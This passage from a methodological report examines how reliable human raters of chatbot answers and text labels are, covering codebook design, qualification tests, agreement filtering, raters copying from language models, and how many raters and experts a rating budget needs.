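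The training examples did shift raters' attention towards content. Untrained raters had commented nearly twice as often on form, such as spelling and style. But a passage of about 100 words might contain no reliable sign of its author. Telling who wrote a text is also different from judging how good it is, and GPT-3 is long obsolete. Even so, directing raters' attention to the right features doesn't guarantee that they will judge those features correctly.

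### Rewriting the codebook

Raters may also disagree because the instructions are unclear, and rewriting them could then help more than training. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated yes-or-no labelling tasks from 14 political science studies. Each of the three labelled 100 texts per study using a written codebook, without practising or discussing difficult cases. Their alpha was only about 0.27 when they judged whether a text concerned an adversary's domestic politics.

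They then rewrote that codebook with clearer definitions, explicit rules for what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. When they labelled the same texts again, alpha rose to about 0.64. Their familiarity with the texts could explain some of the rise, as could having written the new codebook themselves. But their agreement with most of the recent language models in the study also rose under the new codebook, reaching 0.54 to 0.64 for several models. The models retained nothing from the earlier round, so the new wording must have helped.

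Longer instructions aren't always better. Two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, agreed less with the three researchers under the new codebook. Crowd raters who skim long guidelines might not benefit either. *Does Benchmarking of Rating Scales Improve Ratings of Search Performance* found that a written list of benchmarks wasn't enough even for some specialists, who were handlers of search dogs, and suggested adding discussion and examples.

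A codebook can also increase agreement by leading raters to make the same mistakes. Nakamura and colleagues warn that a rule to label every unclear text "no" may raise agreement but make the labels less valid. Similarly, if a chatbot rubric told raters to give full marks for accuracy unless they were sure of an error, crowd raters would agree almost perfectly about the gallstone answer, even if their scores were wrong.

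Nakamura and colleagues also recruited 165 Americans online and randomly assigned each person to one codebook, with about 11 people per codebook. Everyone labelled 20 texts, half of which the language models had disagreed on. The crowd agreed with the three researchers less than the models did, whether or not the researchers agreed fairly well with each other on the task.

Two crowd raters were 14 percentage points more likely to label a text differently if it had divided the models, so they weren't clicking at random. They had trouble with the same texts as everyone else, but made more errors or read the rules more loosely. They had no practice or feedback, so the result shows only what a shared codebook achieves without training.

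### Testing raters before hiring them

Projects can select raters before the work starts, using a qualification test, or during it, using gold questions, which are tasks with known answers mixed with the ordinary ones. They also use attention checks, which only test whether someone is reading.

In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) screened 200 Mechanical Turk workers who had each completed more than 1,000 tasks, with at least 99% approved. The workers studied definitions and worked examples, described the instructions in their own words, and then answered yes-or-no questions about the quality of three summaries. The test included a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and choose particular answers.

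62 of the 200 raters missed that instruction despite their nearly perfect approval rates. An approval rate is evidently a poor predictor of whether someone will read carefully, perhaps because many people who post tasks approve almost everything. The low pay, about $2 an hour for this test, may also have contributed.

Only 26 workers made at most one mistake when checked against the researchers' answers. Zhang and colleagues invited them to rate another 40 summaries, about an hour's work, and 12 finished. Recruiting those 12 cost $514, or about $43 each. That is cheap for a long project, adding about 4 cents per rating if each person goes on to do 1,000.

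Removing everyone who failed the attention check raised the average alpha on the qualification test from 0.25 to 0.41. This is better evidence of improvement than the rise in HelpSteer2, where the filter kept ratings that agreed with each other. The attention check removed people for ignoring an instruction, regardless of how they rated the summaries.

When the final 12 workers scored how well summaries captured the important information, their alpha was 0.40. The highest kappa between two workers was 0.55, while the highest between two researchers who did the same task was 0.27. This comparison slightly favors the workers, because 12 workers form 66 pairs and three researchers form only three, which gave the workers many more chances to produce a pair with high agreement.

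Zhang and colleagues report that the workers agreed with each other but matched experts' judgements less closely than expected, and conclude that the workers need more training in correctness. The qualification test had selected people who read carefully and agreed with each other, but it contained only three summaries, too few to cover many kinds of error.

Short tests also reject many good raters. Suppose a test has 18 yes-or-no questions and allows one mistake. Someone who answers 95% of such questions correctly will pass 77% of the time. Someone who gets 90% right will pass 45% of the time, and someone who gets 80% right will pass 10% of the time. The raters who pass are better on average, but they still include a few weak ones.

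For attributes that depend on values, a gold question can select raters for their opinions instead of their care. If researchers decide that a borderline response is harmful and drop every rater who disagrees, the remaining raters will agree about harm partly because they share the researchers' tolerance for risk.

### When filtering removes the right answer

Many projects don't have known answers for most of their tasks, so they remove raters who often disagree with the others. This works well if most errors are random, but it fails if a minority of raters sees something that the majority misses.

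Suppose 20people check the same 100 medical answers for false statements. Twenty of the answers contain an error that only someone with medical knowledge would notice. Three of the raters are nurses who catch all of these errors, and the other 17 miss them all. Everyone agrees about the remaining 80 answers. On the 20 faulty answers, two raters picked at random agree 73% of the time, so average agreement across all 100 answers is about 95%.

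An agreement filter would flag the three nurses, because they are the only raters who disagree with the majority. Removing them raises agreement to 100% but doesn't change the majority vote, which is wrong about all 20 answers either way. But a developer who has a doctor check every answer with at least one objection would catch all 20 errors with the nurses included and none without them.

Weighting raters differently instead of removing them doesn't necessarily solve this. Hakimi and colleagues used one such method, Dawid–Skene, as one of their checks. It estimates each rater's competence from the pattern of everyone's labels, without known answers, and gives more weight to those it estimates to be more competent. With the 20 raters above, it would probably treat the 17 as reliable and the nurses as error-prone.

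The developer could avoid the mistake by planting known errors, including some that take specialist knowledge to spot, and checking who finds them. The nurses would then score highest. Asking raters to explain their objections also helps, because it is much safer to remove a rater who objects often and can't give good reasons.

### Raters who use a language model

Crowd raters can paste a task into a chatbot and copy its answer. Nakamura and colleagues tried to prevent this by disabling copy and paste and adding checks for bots. These measures make using a chatbot harder, but a rater can still photograph the screen with a phone.

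Agreement statistics won't necessarily reveal that a language model has secretly replaced a rater. He and colleagues replaced each person's ratings in turn with a model's, recalculated the group's agreement (alpha), and tested whether it stayed within a range they had chosen as close enough. It did for film ratings. They couldn't show that it did for fact-checks of politicians' statements, though that doesn't prove a model would stand out there. They wanted to find out when a model could openly replace a person, but a secret replacement would be just as hard to detect.

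Using a model may bring a crowd rater's scores closer to the experts'. Models agreed with experts more than lay raters did in several of the studies of tone and in the work by Nakamura and colleagues. But a developer who only wants good labels could query the model directly for a fraction of the price.

The damage is greater when the developer needs independent human judgement. People often rate responses to check an AI judge, and if some of them copy their answers from a similar model, the AI judge will look better than it is. Copying also reduces the number of independent opinions. If four out of ten raters copy from the same model, and its random errors are as large as a person's, the average of the ten ratings is only as precise as the average of about 4.5 independent ones, even though the identical answers make the raters appear to agree more.

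### How many raters are enough?

The Spearman–Brown formula can be turned round to find how many raters an average needs to reach a target reliability, given the reliability R of one rater:

number of raters = target × (1 − R) / (R × (1 − target))

The table applies it to reliabilities from earlier sections, treating HelpSteer2's weighted kappas before selection as if they were intraclass correlations.

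| Rating | One rater | Raters for 0.70 | Raters for 0.80 | Raters for 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay raters on endorsing | 0.08 | 27 | 46 | 104 |
| HelpSteer2 raters on coherence | 0.17 | 11 | 20 | 44 |
| Lay raters on soothing | 0.29 | 6 | 10 | 22 |
| HelpSteer2 raters on correctness | 0.47 | 3 | 5 | 10 |

About three ratings per response is common, which is too few to reach a reliability of 0.80 in any of these rows. Going from 0.80 to 0.90 more than doubles the number of ratings needed. The figure of 46 ratings for endorsing is very uncertain. The confidence interval for the lay raters' reliability extended up to 0.19, at which about 17 ratings would be enough.

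A developer needs this many raters only if the scores of individual responses matter, for example to decide which ones to delete. Collecting one rating on each of many responses gives a more precise estimate of a chatbot's average score. Suppose one rater's reliability is 0.29 and scores have a standard deviation of 1 point. With 1,000 ratings, the standard error of the average is 0.03 points if 1,000 responses get one rating each, and 0.06 points if 100 responses get ten each.

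### Errors that don't average out

Suppose that each crowd rater's score for an answer's accuracy is the true score, plus half a point because they all miss the same error, plus a personal error with a standard deviation of 1 point. Averaging k of them gives:

average squared error = 0.5² + 1² / k

The average squared error is 1.25 for one crowd rater, 0.35 for ten and 0.27 for 46, and it can't fall below 0.25 however many raters the developer hires. An expert who notices the error, and whose scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.6, has an average squared error of 0.36, so ten crowd raters are about as good as one such expert. Two such experts have an average squared error of 0.18, which is lower than any number of crowd raters can reach.

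Adding raters may not close the gap on endorsing, since the majority of lay raters often missed it when both experts saw it. Using 46 raters per reply instead of about three would make the crowd's scores far more repeatable, but it wouldn't help the crowd catch endorsements that most people don't see.

### One budget, spent four ways

Suppose a developer has $3,200 to estimate the average accuracy, from 1 to 5, of a chatbot's answers to medical questions. Hakimi and colleagues paid crowd raters £9 an hour, about $12, plus a platform fee of one third. At those rates, a three-minute crowd rating costs $0.80. If a doctor earns $160 an hour and takes six minutes per rating, an expert rating costs $16.

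The example also assumes that one crowd rating has a reliability of 0.3 and one expert rating 0.7, and that both kinds of rating have a standard deviation of 1.2 points. Crowd raters are assumed to score 0.4 points too high on average because they miss errors, while experts are right on average. The assumed correlation between one crowd rating and one expert rating is 0.4, close to the maximum of 0.46 that these reliabilities allow.

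The developer could spend everything on crowd raters or everything on experts. A third option is to have crowd raters score many answers and experts score a random sample of the same answers, then correct one with the other:

corrected average = experts' average on the sample + w × (crowd's average on all answers − crowd's average on the sample)

Both crowd averages include the crowd's extra 0.4 points, so subtracting one from the other removes them. The remaining difference shows whether the sample happened to contain unusually good or bad answers. In this example, the best weight w is 0.4, the correlation between the two kinds of rating.

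The developer could also use a language model's ratings instead of the crowd's. Assume the model's ratings cost 1 cent each, correlate with experts' ratings at 0.6 and also have a standard deviation of 1.2. Each answer gets one rating from each source used.

| What the developer buys | Constant error | Random error (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 crowd ratings | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| 200 expert ratings | 0 | 0.08 |
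| 2,000 crowd ratings, corrected with 100 expert ratings | 0 | 0.11 |
| 4,000 model ratings, corrected with 197 expert ratings | 0 | 0.07 |

The 4,000 crowd ratings give the most precise estimate but also the most misleading. Correcting them removes the constant error, but the result is slightly worse than using experts alone because the crowd ratings cost half the budget and correlate only weakly with the experts' scores. At these prices, splitting the budget between crowd raters and experts can beat 200 expert ratings only if that correlation is above about 0.43. Model ratings help a little because they leave nearly all the money for experts.

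A developer who only wants to know which of two chatbots is more accurate may not need experts. If crowd raters overrate both by the same 0.4 points, the error cancels out. Two thousand crowd ratings per chatbot would estimate the difference with a standard error of 0.04, compared with 0.17 for 100 expert ratings per chatbot. But if one chatbot sounds more assertive, crowd raters may wrongly favour it, as Hosking and colleagues' results suggest.

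The correction works only if the experts check a random sample of answers. If they checked only the answers that divided the crowd, they would never see those that every rater wrongly passed, which might well include the gallstone answer. Nakamura and colleagues use a random sample for a similar correction, which estimates how many texts are ambiguous. They recommend reviewing the texts on which models disagree only for improving a codebook.
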